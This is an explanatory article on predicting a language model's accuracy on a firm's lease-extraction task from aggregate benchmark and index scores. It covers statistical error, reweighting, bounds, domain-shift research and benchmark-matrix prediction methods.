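# Estimating how reliable an AI model will be on one task from its aggregate evaluation scores

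## What an aggregate score reports and what a deployer needs to know

Developers, independent testers and government institutes test large language models and usually publish an aggregate score, which averages a model's results over many questions, tasks or benchmarks. A deployer, meaning a person or firm that wants to use the model, needs to know how often it will be right on one kind of work. Estimating this from the aggregate score is an old statistical problem. Survey statisticians face it when they estimate one county's poverty rate from a national sample, and psychologists face it when they judge from an exam how a candidate would do on other questions.

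### Items, benchmarks and indexes

An item is one test question or test case with a way to mark the answer right or wrong. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items, together with rules for presenting them to a model and marking its answers. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement, calls such a collection an "evaluation" in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A task is the kind of work that the items represent. The local task is the narrow kind of work, with its own mix of inputs, that a deployer will use the model for.

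An index puts several benchmarks together. A current example is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. It has nine components, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists their sizes, weights and marking rules:

| Component | Items | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 91 | 15% | Rating from comparisons with other models' work, plus a checklist |
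| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 657 | 5% | Share of objectives met; zero for breaking a guardrail |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 100 | 5% | Meeting every criterion on a checklist |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 132 | 15% | Tests and a checklist; zero for failing any blocking check |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 66 | 10% | Passing a test suite |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research work) | 70 | 15% | Passing a test suite |
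| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 40 | 10% | Correct answer |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 15% | Correct answer (10%); not guessing wrongly (5%) |
| HLE-Diamond (reasoning and knowledge) | 1,000 | 10% | Correct answer |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led this index in November 2026 with 65 points, against a median of 40 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The score is a weighted average of different measures, not the percentage of questions answered correctly. The AA-Briefcase component, for example, starts as an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, from which Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 before dividing by 2,000. The research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science and the factual questions in AA-Omniscience each count for 15% of the index, but there are so many more questions that one task moves the index about 43 times as far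 as one question. A model's score can also change between versions of the index even if the model doesn't, because the components change. For version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped three components, added two and revised three more.

The research organisation Epoch AI says its Epoch Capabilities Index combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. Epoch AI infers which benchmarks are harder from the results of models that have taken several of the same ones, and a model gets a higher value by doing well on the hard ones. The units are arbitrary, with the scale set by assigning 130 and 150 to two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own domain.

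Either kind of index can rise while some narrower ability falls. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but 3 points lower on a separate coding index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) traces that loss to a 14-point drop on a single component, where the model left out key facts more often than before. The ranking of two models can also differ between a general index and a narrower one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general Epoch scale and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167, so a buyer who relied on the general index would have picked the weaker model for coding.

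### A firm with a stack of leases

Suppose a firm wants a model to extract termination clauses (who may end the lease, when, and with how much notice) from leases. The model's public aggregate score is 88%. For simplicity, assume this is the share of about 5,000 public items the model answered correctly, although the indexes above are not simple shares. The firm has run the model on 40 of its own leases and had a lawyer mark the output. Each marked lease is a local label, meaning an item from the local task on which someone has reliably marked the model's answer. The model got 30 of the 40 right, so the direct estimate, which is the share of local items it got right and uses no other information, is 75%.

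The firm wants to know what share of all the leases it will process, say over the next year, the model would get right. Nobody can observe that share in advance, and both 88% and 75% are proxies for it.

Even a specialised legal index can test very little of what lease extraction involves. The Legal Index in Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives 30% of its weight to recall of the law and 25% to multi-step office work. The component closest to lease extraction, GDP.pdf, tests reading long documents and counts for 10%.

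### Four reasons for the gap

The firm's result can differ from the aggregate score because of chance in a finite sample, a different mix of items, a different kind of task or marking standard, or a different setup around the model.

Chance is the one that a formula can handle. If the model's true accuracy on the firm's leases is p, each lease scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a score is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent leases divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the share in a sample and the true share:

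standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.75 and n = 40, the standard error is 0.068, or about 7 percentage points. The usual rough 95% range, two standard errors either way, runs from 61% to 89%, which barely includes the public figure of 88%. A more direct check is to calculate the chance of getting 30 or fewer right out of 40 if p were 0.88, which is slightly under 2%. So luck could explain the whole gap but probably does not, though it may well explain some of it. Luck hardly affects the public score, because with 5,000 items its standard error is under half a percentage point.

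The firm's score depends partly on luck, both in whether it drew easy or hard leases and in how the model happened to do on each run. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) models a benchmark as a sample of items, each with its own success rate, meaning the chance that the model gets that item right on a single run. If the firm runs each lease once, the formula already accounts for both kinds of luck. But it assumes that the leases are independent. Forty leases written from three landlords' templates carry less information than forty unrelated ones, so the real uncertainty is larger than 7 points.

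Even without chance variation, a model's accuracy on a task can differ from its aggregate score because the mix of items is different. Suppose, using invented rates, that the model is right 94% of the time when the answer is in one passage and 64% of the time when it has to combine several. If 80% of the public items have their answer in one passage, the aggregate is 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 64 = 88%. In the firm's leases, a later amendment may change the termination clause, so the model has to combine the two passages. If only 40% of the leases keep the whole clause in one place, the same model gets 0.4 × 94 + 0.6 × 64 = 76%.

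The deployer's task may also differ in kind from the benchmark's, or be marked more strictly. These two differences are hard to separate because the marking standard is part of what defines a task. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for its 100 items, or about 13 each, and an answer earns credit only if it meets all of its criteria. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 only 51% of the time. With partial credit, the same answers would score 95%. A lawyer who rejects any extraction with a missing notice period is applying the strict standard, regardless of how public benchmarks are marked.

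Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models jobs that Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that two newer models, the top two on Epoch's own index, still fell short of the standard for employees.

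A model's reliability also depends on the deployer's setup, which includes a prompt, whatever supplies the documents, and sometimes tools. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis gives every model the extracted text of every page. If the lease firm's software searches for the word "terminate" and passes on only the paragraphs it finds, then the 30 out of 40 measures the search as much as the model. NAAIMES also warns that different hosting providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. Even on the same benchmark, different testers can get different scores. In one case Epoch AI describes, its own 16 runs averaged 0.55 ± 0.03, while other testers got a different figure. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings but could not determine which ones, because testers often don't report the prompt they used.

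### Bias and variance

Adding more items shrinks only the part of the gap that comes from chance. Statisticians describe that part in terms of variance and the rest as bias. The variance of an estimate is how much it would scatter if the firm repeated the exercise with a fresh set of 40 leases each time. Its bias is the difference between the average of all those repeated estimates and the true value.

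As an estimate of accuracy on leases, the public score of 88% has almost no variance but an unknown bias. The direct estimate of 75% has a large variance, but it is unbiased if the 40 leases are a random draw from the kind the firm will process and the lawyer marks correctly. An estimate's average squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. The aggregate is therefore the better guess on average if the true accuracy on the firm's leases is within about 7 points of 88%, and the direct estimate is better if it is further away. The firm cannot tell from the aggregate score alone which case applies.

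The proviso about marking may not hold. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement, explains that systematic error, unlike random error, does not average out as items are added. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies this to benchmarks marked by another language model. Some of the error comes from a particular judge being lenient or harsh toward a particular system, and only adding judges reduces it. If the firm replaced its lawyer with one automatic judge and marked 4,000 leases, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points, but the judge's bias would not shrink.

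### These questions, or questions like these

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drawn a distinction that makes the firm's difficulty more exact. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. The point estimates often come out alike. The uncertainty does not, because generalized accuracy has to allow for the fact that the benchmark's makers could have picked other questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalized accuracy. The standard error given above is valid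 for generalized accuracy and too wide for benchmark accuracy. (NIST also fits mixed models, which narrow the intervals at the price of further assumptions.)

Benchmark accuracy does not cover the firm's leases, because they are not in the public benchmark. Generalized accuracy may not cover them either, because it applies, roughly speaking, only to documents that the same process could have produced as the benchmark's items. A bigger public benchmark would narrow the interval around the 88%, but the interval would still be for the wrong quantity. The distinction is useful again for the firm's own files. The score of 30 out of 40 is a result for these particular leases, but the firm wants the figure for leases like these, and the 7-point standard error applies to that figure.

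### What the firm has to start from

The methods that can help depend on what data already exist for the local task. Prediction is easiest when someone has already run other models on it. If the firm had kept graded results for ten earlier models on its leases, it could see how local accuracy rose with the public score and use that trend to predict the new model's accuracy. This is interpolation if the new model's public score falls within the range of the ten, and extrapolation, which is riskier, if it is higher than all of them.

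Often a firm has local items but no results, such as a folder of leases on which nobody has run a model. It can compare the leases with public items of known difficulty, or it can start running a model on them and marking the answers, as the firm with 40 labels did. Sometimes the firm has only a description of the task, because the contract is not yet signed or the documents are confidential. Any figure is then a synthetic estimate, a prediction of local accuracy that uses results on other tasks or from other models but no local labels, and the firm has no data of its own to check it against.

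Some of the evidence about how well such predictions work is mathematical and concerns the limits on what an average can imply about its parts. Other evidence comes from prediction experiments, which hide known results and test whether a method can recover them. *Beyond Scores* (2026), for example, estimated the abilities of 41 models on one mathematics benchmark and predicted which items they would get right on another. It measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that an item the model got right had received a higher prediction than one it got wrong. The average AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. Using a model's overall accuracy as the prediction gave exactly 0.5, no better than guessing, because it assigns every item the same probability. All of the benchmarks were in mathematics, though, and leases differ much more from public test questions than one mathematics test does from another.

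Other researchers run models on the same items repeatedly to see how consistent the answers are. A group at Princeton University did this with 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, and calls the findings preliminary. The group also points to a growing number of field reports in which AI agents did worse in deployment than their benchmark scores had suggested.

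## What follows from an aggregate score by mathematics alone

Suppose the benchmark behind the 88% contains some leases, but its publisher releases only the overall figure. The leases are a slice of the benchmark, meaning a subset of its items. The overall figure can limit how well or badly the model did on a slice, but if the slice is small, the model could have scored anywhere from 0% to 100% on it.

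### The range for one slice

Call the aggregate a, the slice's share of the items w, the model's accuracy on the slice s and its accuracy on everything else r. The aggregate is a weighted average:

a = w·s + (1 − w)·r

Solving for s gives s = (a − (1 − w)·r) / w. The firm doesn't know r, but r has to lie between 0 and 1. The slice accuracy is lowest if the model got everything else right (r = 1) and highest if it got everything else wrong (r = 0). Since s must also lie between 0 and 1,

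max(0, (a − (1 − w)) / w) ≤ s ≤ min(1, a / w)

For an aggregate of 88% on 5,000 items, the formula gives these ranges:

| Slice's share | Items in slice | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 0% | 100% |
| 12% | 600 | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 76% | 100% |
| 95% | 4,750 | 87% | 93% |

The model got 600 items wrong, and all 600 could be leases. In general, a model can fail every item in any slice whose share of the benchmark is at most 1 − a. A score of 0% on a slice would be unusual, but the aggregate alone doesn't rule it out. If the benchmark contains no leases, nothing follows about the model's accuracy on leases from the aggregate, however high it is.

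Social scientists have used limits of this kind since Duncan and Davis published theirs in 1953. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) applies them to the share of black voters who chose Donald Trump, which can't be calculated from precinct totals, and notes that the ranges are generally wide. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) states bounds of this type for the difference between two groups and shows that they are sharp without further information. Every value inside them is consistent with the published totals, so no calculation from those totals alone can narrow them.

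A firm's work need not match any one slice of the benchmark. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives a more general bound. If no kind of document is more than three times as common in the firm's work as in the benchmark, the model's error rate on that work is at most three times its benchmark error rate, here 3 × 12% = 36%. (For a 20% slice, the multiple is five, and 5 × 12% = 60% error matches the 40% accuracy in the table.) The bound assumes that the same input has the same correct answer in the benchmark and in the firm's work. Using it also requires knowing the multiple, and according to the paper, learning such ratios can take unrealistically large samples.

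A published score for a narrower category is more useful, because the same formula applies inside it. If the model scored 90% on contracts and half of those contracts are leases, it got between 80% and 100% of the leases right, even if contracts make up only a twentieth of the benchmark.

### Reweighting published category scores

When a publisher gives scores by category, the firm can replace the benchmark's mix with its own. It multiplies each category's accuracy by that category's share of local work and adds up the results. With invented figures:

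| Category | Share of public items | Public accuracy | Share of the firm's leases | Accuracy × local share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in one passage | 70% | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Clause amended later | 20% | 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Poor scan | 10% | 65% | 20% | 13.0% |
| Total | 100% | 88% | 100% | 79.0% |

Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. The firm needs someone to sort a sample of leases into the three groups, but that person doesn't have to be a lawyer. Importance weighting gives the same 79% by weighting each public item by its category's local share divided by its public share, so a one-passage item counts 0.43 times, an amended one 2.5 times and a poor scan twice. Importance weighting also works without categories if the firm can estimate how much more common each kind of input is locally.

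The 79% is a synthetic estimate, and it is right only if accuracy within each category is the same in both places. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds this assumption into its deployment-weighted scores, which combine a few checked answers with many automatic gradings. The assumption can easily fail. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports accuracy on the same tasks before and after changes that a category label would probably not reflect. Adding typos to a task about prices lowered accuracy from 96% to 80%. Rewording the template of a task about the roles of people in a sentence lowered it from 98% to 71%. Other changes had little effect, such as longer inputs, which lowered accuracy on one task by one percentage point.

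The firm's 40 marked leases offer only a weak check on the assumption. Their 75% is four points below the reweighted figure. Chance could easily explain that gap, but so could an assumption that is wrong by several points. Finer categories make the assumption more believable. If the benchmark separated typed amendments from handwritten ones, for example, the firm would be comparing more similar documents, but each group would have fewer public items.

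### How many public items still count

Weighting makes an average noisier, because a few items with large weights can dominate it. If every item's result y has variance v, the weighted average Σwy / Σw has variance v·Σw² / (Σw)², where w now stands for an item's weight. A plain average of n items has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of equally weighted items that would be as precise, called the effective sample size:

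effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the table above, 3,500 items have a weight of 0.43, 1,000 have a weight of 2.5, and 500 have a weight of 2. The weights add up to 5,000 and their squares to about 8,900, so the effective sample size is about 2,800. That is still enough to keep the standard error under one point.

Suppose that 90% of the firm's leases are of a kind that makes up only 25 of the 5,000 public items. Each of the 25 gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.005 = 180, and the other 4,975 get about 0.1. The effective sample size falls to about 31 (an approximation, because the formula treats all items as equally variable). The whole public benchmark is then less informative about the firm's work than the firm's own 40 leases, even if the assumption about categories holds. Shrinkage, which small-area estimation uses, can make an estimate from so few items more stable. But if the benchmark has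 no items of that kind, reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

### Why unmarked leases are not enough

A firm often has many leases that nobody has marked with the correct answers. It can run the model on all of them and record the model's answers and confidence, but it cannot calculate the model's accuracy from this material without further assumptions.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 such leases come with a letter changing the notice period, and the model ignores the letters. Its answers for those 200 leases are wrong if the tenants agreed to the changes and right if they didn't. The folder and the model's output are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these must return the same estimate. Accuracy differs by 20 points between the cases, so the estimate is off by at least 10 points in one of them. If the correct answers could change without restriction, accuracy could differ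 by 100 points and the estimate could be off by 50.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves results of this type for training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. Even if each input keeps its correct label in a new setting, training without labelled examples from that setting is not guaranteed to succeed. The inputs in the two settings must also be similar, and some available classifier must do well in both. The paper also gives pairs of problems that look the same in the training data, where reweighting that data greatly improves learning in one problem and badly harms it in the other.

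*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument from training a classifier to measuring its accuracy. Even with complete knowledge of the labelled public data and the unlabelled local inputs, an evaluator can work out an arbitrary classifier's local accuracy only if the data, together with assumptions about what has changed, determine how likely each label is for each local input. Those probabilities would also be enough to build the best possible classifier, so in general measuring accuracy without local labels is as hard as solving the task.

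Even two mild assumptions can conflict. Garg and colleagues show this with bell curves, but an example about leases shows it with only arithmetic. A crude classifier predicts that the tenant may leave early whenever a lease has a section headed "Break". Half of the public leases give the tenant that right. The heading appears in 90% of those and in 30% of the others, so the classifier is correct 80% of the time. In the firm's folder, 84% of leases have the heading, compared with 60% of the public leases.

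The heading may predict the right as well as it does in the public data, where 75% of leases with it give the right and 87.5% of leases without it don't. Local accuracy would then be 0.84 × 75 + 0.16 × 87.5 = 77%. This is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each answer for a given input doesn't. Alternatively, landlords may use the heading as before, but 90% of the firm's leases give the right. That would also put the heading in 84% of leases, but accuracy would be 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 70 = 88%. This is label shift, where the mix of correct answers changes. The firm's unmarked leases fit both explanations equally well, but only the first implies that the classifier has got worse.

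### Accuracy on the line

The proofs allow for any change, but many real changes might be less extreme. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, mostly image classifiers. They measured each model's accuracy on data like its training data (in-distribution) and on data from elsewhere (out-of-distribution), then plotted one against the other. On many pairs of datasets, the models fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on a later reconstruction of its test set. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%.

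The line is straight on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve and so stretches differences near 0% and 100%. It usually isn't the line on which both accuracies are equal. If local accuracy were always 0.5 probit units below public accuracy, a model with 88% public accuracy would have 75% local accuracy, and one with 98% would have 94%.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (random guessing) to 95%. When a line does hold, it is mostly because better models are better at most things. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the effect of in-distribution performance before comparing language models' results on different out-of-distribution tests. If a firm is choosing between two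 models that both have a public score of 88%, the line predicts the same performance on leases for both, however much they actually differ.

More recent work suggests that the lines partly come from averaging. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched seven test sets for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, and found them in all seven, covering between 6% and 75% of the examples. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was +0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 out of 71,433 images. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. In wildlife photographs, the subset contained a disproportionate share of animals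 that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared.

The researchers found the subsets using one group of models and tested them on another, so the pattern isn't just an accident of the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation. Because the method looks for the worst case, it shows that such subsets exist and can be large, but not that a typical local task is one. In an MIT article by Jarvis, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes the stronger claim that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. However, the researchers counted a correlation of −0.3 as a reversal, which does not imply that the top model comes last. They also tested no text model more advanced than GPT-2, so whether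 current language models behave the same way on subsets of leases is an open question.

One possible cause is a spurious correlation, a shortcut that works in familiar data and fails elsewhere, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives conditions under which a test exposes reliance on shortcuts, and the line disappears when they hold. Most leading test sets still show the line, which suggests that they lack the shifts that make shortcuts fail. A line on those tests is therefore weak evidence that accuracy will carry over to a new client's leases.

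### Agreement and confidence

Fitting the line normally takes marked local results from other models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed using how often models agree with each other instead. This can be measured without marking any inputs. The researchers plotted how often pairs of neural networks agreed on familiar data against how often they agreed on new data. When accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A firm could run ten models on its folder, fit the line to their agreement rates and use it to convert a public accuracy into a local one. The method is unsuitable if the agreement rates don't form a line. The researchers did not claim that the pattern is universal, and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that for fine-tuned versions of large pretrained models,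 it appears only when the set of models is carefully built to be diverse.

Diversity may be hard to find among current language models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 of them in pairs, on a scale where 0 means two models fail together no more often than chance. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167, and even the least similar averaged 0.086. The agreement method can still work when models share mistakes, if those mistakes are equally common on public and local inputs. But if all ten models ignore the letters in the lease folder, they will agree on a wrong answer.

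Other methods rely on the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues choose a threshold so that the share of public answers above it equals the public accuracy, then use the share of local answers above the same threshold as the predicted local accuracy. Suppose public accuracy is 88%, and 88% of public answers have a confidence above 0.7. If 80% of the lease answers do, the predicted local accuracy is 80%. In their 2022 tests, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods, including this one and agreement, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most did well when images were artificially corrupted, but they generally failed on natural changes, such as a new camera location or a different population. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the failures to relying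 on a single model, whose predictions become biased when the inputs change, and adds a second model for guidance.

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested nine language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten science and mathematics benchmarks. They trained a small classifier to predict whether an answer was right from how uncertain the model had been at each word or word fragment, then averaged its predictions over benchmarks it had not seen to estimate accuracy. Training on one easy and one very hard benchmark gave a mean absolute error (average distance between predicted and measured accuracy) of 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. Training on two benchmarks of medium difficulty gave 9 to 19 points, and training on a single benchmark typically gave 20 to 27. The best version of Garg and colleagues' threshold method had a median error of 8 points.

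If the model's true accuracy were 75%, an estimate based on marking 19 randomly chosen leases would be off by about 8 points on average. By marking them, the firm would also learn whether the letters counted.

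## Experiments that predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others

Marking leases takes a lawyer's time, but a new model often comes with dozens of public scores that the firm can use for free. Several groups of researchers have measured how well such scores predict a missing one. They arrange published results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, hide some of the scores, predict them from the rest, and compare the predictions with the hidden values. The firm's lease test would be another column, and the score the firm wants would be the new model's entry in that column.

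### What low rank means

The rest of the table helps only if its columns are related. In this invented example they are related perfectly:

| | Science questions | Coding | Lease test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Older model B | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| New model | 72% | 54% | ? |

The coding score is always three quarters of the science score and the lease score is five quarters of it, so the missing score must be 90%. A table like this, whose rows are all multiples of the same row, has rank 1. It can be reproduced from one number per model and one per benchmark. In a table of rank 2, each model has two numbers, perhaps one for general ability and one for a leaning toward coding, and each benchmark has a weight for each of them. Real scores are never this regular, but a table of them is approximately low-rank if a few numbers per model reproduce most of the differences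 in it.

Like language models, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in their scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. That factor accounts for about 66% of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a general factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.82 between benchmarks, but only 0.04 between HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, which tests hard general knowledge.

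These percentages depend on which models are in the sample. If the sample includes both very weak and very strong models, most of the variation will be in general ability. For a firm choosing among five leading models, a general factor would probably explain much less of the difference between them.

### Earlier predictions

Some earlier work predicted scores from the computing power used to train a model. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used 36 model sizes and two large collections of tasks, BIG-Bench and MMLU. The researchers fitted S-shaped curves to the weaker models and checked them against the stronger ones. For aggregate scores, the mean absolute error was 6 percentage points when they predicted across a tenfold increase in computing power. Single tasks were less predictable, with errors below 10% for more than half of them but much larger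 for some. Averaging probably explains part of the difference, because errors in opposite directions on different tasks partly cancel in an aggregate but not in a prediction for a single task.

In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which use models' existing scores. They reduced each model's scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks to a few capability values, then fitted a separate predictor from those values to each task of interest. A firm with results for ten older models might do something similar. The method works best when nearly every model has a score on every standard benchmark, and the tables that Ruan and colleagues released were nearly complete.

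### How BenchPress works

Public scores for current models are much patchier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected them from developers' announcements, technical reports and leaderboards. They kept one setting per model and one version of each benchmark, since near-duplicates would have given away each other's scores. They also dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8 models. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the cells. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the rest in four steps:

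1. **Logit transform.** Each percentage s becomes log(s / (100 − s)). Like the probit scale, this stretches differences near 0% and 100%.
2. **Standardization.** BenchPress subtracts the benchmark's average from each transformed score and divides by the benchmark's standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model.
3. **Fitting.** The predicted value for a model on a benchmark is

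   overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The model offset is how far the model's average lies above or below the overall average, and the benchmark offset is the same measure for the benchmark. The two u's belong to the model and the two v's to the benchmark. BenchPress chooses them to fit the known scores, with a penalty on large values to reduce overfitting to noise. It alternates between solving for the u's with the v's fixed and solving for the v's with the u's fixed. It does this from ten random starting points and averages the results.
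4. **Inversion.** BenchPress undoes the standardization and the logit transform to get back to a percentage.

Suppose the firm has run a dozen older models on its lease test, and their logit-transformed scores have a mean of 1.0 (equivalent to 73%) and a standard deviation of 0.8. The new model averages 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on the public benchmarks it has been run on, so its offset is 0.9. The overall average and the benchmark offset are both zero because the scores are standardized. The two-factor term subtracts 0.5 because the lease test depends on reading long documents and this model is strongest at mathematics. The predicted standardized score is therefore 0.4, which converts to 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.32 on the logit scale, or 79%. Without the two-factor term, the prediction would have been 85%.

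Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two factors because that number gave the smallest error on hidden scores. In blocks of the table without gaps, two factors also accounted for 91 to 98% of the variation among models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the block with the most benchmarks (13) has only 6 models, and five factors would account for all the variation among 6 models. The first factor follows general capability. The second separates long-document and coding benchmarks from web-search and competition-mathematics ones.

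### How large the errors are

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random part of each model's scores and predicted them, then repeated this with other random splits. The median prediction was off by 4.6 percentage points. Using each benchmark's average score as the prediction gave a median error of about 10 points, and an adapted version of observational scaling laws, which used the eight most widely reported benchmarks, gave 5.9. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress had an error of 4.4 points.

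The method's advantage over a simple guess varies from table to table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also built tables from two other collections of results, HELM and Every Eval Ever. The method's median error was 2.9 points on both, but guessing each benchmark's median would have given 4.1 on HELM and 7.0 on Every Eval Ever. An error can be small just because the models in a table have similar scores.

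They also had the language model GPT-5.5 predict scores from those of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it wasn't. Some of the advantage from having the names may come from leaderboards in its training data, which wouldn't help with a private lease test because no leaderboard exists for it.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the rest of a model's scores from its scores on five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 points. The five were GPQA Diamond (science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). With five cheaper benchmarks, the median error was 4.55 points. Both figures understate the error, because the researchers chose the benchmarks using the same table on which they measured it and counted the five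 known scores as predictions with zero error. They warn against treating the results as estimates of how well a fixed set of five would work elsewhere.

A more realistic test used 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each, BenchPress learned only from models released earlier, then received 1, 5 or 10 of the new model's scores and predicted the others. The median error was 9.20 points after one score, 4.83 after five and 2.57 after ten. Here too, the revealed scores count as zero errors, which matters most for models with few scores:

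| Model | Published scores | Median error, 1 revealed | 5 revealed | 10 revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so with ten revealed, its list of errors has ten zeros and eleven real errors. The median is the 11th smallest of these, so the 0.5 is the smallest real error, from the benchmark BenchPress predicted best. The zeros make little difference for the three models with 65 or more scores, whose errors after ten revealed scores were between 4 and 6 points. That range is a better guide than 2.57 to the typical error in predicting a missing score.

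### Which scores are hard to predict

For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the other benchmark whose scores correlated most closely with its own. The median of these correlations was 0.97. Some of these matches are due to chance in small samples. For example, a benchmark of office work and one of web searching have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models, all of them leading ones, have scores on both.

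A safety suite had the weakest match, at 0.62, followed by MRCR, which tests finding details in very long texts, at 0.68. OmniDocBench, which tests converting document pages into text, was also among the five hardest to match. Lease extraction combines the last two skills, so it may be one of the harder tasks to predict.

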